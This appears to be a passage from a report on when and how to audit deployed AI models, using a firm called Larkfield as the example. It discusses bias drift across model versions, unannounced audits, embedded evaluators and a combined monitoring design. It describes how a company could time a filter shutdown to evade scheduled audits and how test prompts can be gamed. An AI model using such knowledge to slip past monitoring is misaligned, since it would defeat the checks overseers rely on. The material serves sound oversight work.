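Replacing a model can reduce one bias while increasing another. When DeepSeek's newer model invested, it gave elite founders about €9,400 more than others, down from €30,400 with the older model. But the gap in how often it invested in the two groups rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the original measure, money per funded founder, would have reported an improvement.

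Some of the original findings persisted. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round, 16 runs in all. An old audit can therefore help identify which problems to look for, even when its numbers no longer apply. For this reason, Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models together.

Facchini also recommends new audits when a provider changes or retires a model, instead of at fixed intervals. The study supports this for retirements and replacements, which have dates. The notice can be short. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months for these models, although their policies state six. But no provider announced the change in gpt-4.1, which Facchini found by repeating the test a year later. A company that tested only after announcements would have missed it, so the result also supports testing on a schedule.

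The study covers only one task, investment screening. This resembles a bias audit of a hiring tool, but a changed preference for certain universities doesn't show that a model's refusals have changed. Facchini also developed the main hypotheses about change over time after collecting the first two rounds of data. All the models ran on other companies' computers, whereas Larkfield holds its own weights and can confirm that a file is the same one it tested last year.

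### Recent proposals for the timing of audits

A one-year audit certificate works like a timer on stored web data, where a computer keeps using its copy until the time runs out. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that such timers are impractical when data must be very fresh, and proposes an adaptive method instead.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, warning that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding should therefore list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For Larkfield, a measured refusal rate might be valid only while the file's hash, the system prompt and the input filter stay the same. If the server loaded another file, the registry would mark the result as expired without waiting for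 the next audit.

They also match the type of check to the speed of change:

- Auditors examine slow-moving matters in depth at regular intervals. Examples are a company's governance and safety culture.
- A major release or a serious incident leads to an extra review.
- Software continuously monitors things that can change at any time, such as the behaviour of an API or the settings of a server.

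Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work continuously inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also recommend targeted investigations after serious incidents and material changes. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, they suggest periodic reviews, with extra ones after particular events, but only as an interim step.

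Evaluators working continuously inside a company could investigate a change while the evidence is fresh, which would shorten the delay that weakens periodic audits. Experience with this arrangement is limited so far. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic and covered only some of the company's systems for monitoring agents. Later, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a single incident. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such evaluators. A company the size of Larkfield could hardly afford a permanent team, and its model probably doesn't justify one.

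Practitioners seem to agree that audits need to take account of outside changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) drew 43 audit requirements from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. They supported all 43, and their comments led to another requirement about components that another company controls. The survey measured opinions, and nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

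### Unannounced checks

A company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Suppose Larkfield knew the dates of two half-yearly audits and switched off a filter for one month between them. The auditor would never see the filter off. If the audits instead came at random times, still averaging two a year, the chance of at least one falling within that month would be 1 − e<sup>−1/6</sup>, or about 15%. If the filter were off for three months, the chance would be about 39%.

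Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, as one option. Random timing keeps records current somewhat less of the time, because some checks come soon after others and find little. By Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula, a record checked at random intervals is current 1/(1 + λI) of the time, where I is now the average interval. With two changes and an average of one check a month, this gives 33%, compared with 43% for checks at fixed intervals. The loss is acceptable if the purpose is to discourage concealment, but fixed intervals are better for routine record maintenance.

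An auditor with several models also has to decide which ones to check most often. Choosing the fastest-changing models can be a mistake. Suppose one model changes nine times a month and another once, and the auditor can make two checks a month.

| How the auditor divides the checks | Average share of time the two records are current |
|---|---|
| In proportion to how often each model changes | 20% |
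| Equally | 37% |
| Both on the slower model | 39% |

The record for the faster-changing model is outdated again within days, so most of the effort spent auditing it is wasted. The calculation treats both models as equally important, but an auditor would be wrong to ignore the faster-changing one if it made medical decisions. It is better to use reconciliation for that model and save audits for changes that reconciliation can't detect.

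### A combined design for Larkfield

Larkfield could use both methods and give each the work that suits it.

| Check | When | Who does it | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the file hash, system prompt, filters and number format | After every reported change, and every night | Larkfield's software | Unapproved files and lost messages |
| Compare safety with the last fully tested version | Before each release | Larkfield's testers | Small changes that add up |
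| Send a fixed set of prompts through the service that customers use | Every week | Larkfield's software | Changes outside the weights, including ones nobody reported |
| Audit the records, the server and the loop itself | Once a year, plus one unannounced visit | An independent auditor | Errors that the software can't detect |

The nightly reread takes little compute because it hashes files and reads settings without running the model. Under the earlier assumptions, the fields it covers would be current more than 99% of the time. If nothing has changed since the last full test, Larkfield doesn't need to repeat that test.

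The answers to the weekly prompts are harder to interpret, as the variation in Facchini's results shows. Larkfield should first send the set several times in one week, without changing its own files or settings, to learn how much the answers normally vary. It should then investigate only differences larger than that, and regularly replace some of the prompts to make the test harder to game.

The auditor can use the visits to measure how well the loop works. With Larkfield's agreement, the auditor could make harmless changes to a test copy of the service, such as altering a system prompt or loading a file under the wrong name, and count how many the loop detects. If the loop detected all 20 of 20 changes, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that it detects at least 86% of changes of those kinds. Larkfield could then replace the assumed 90% with a measured figure, though only for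 the kinds of change the auditor tried.
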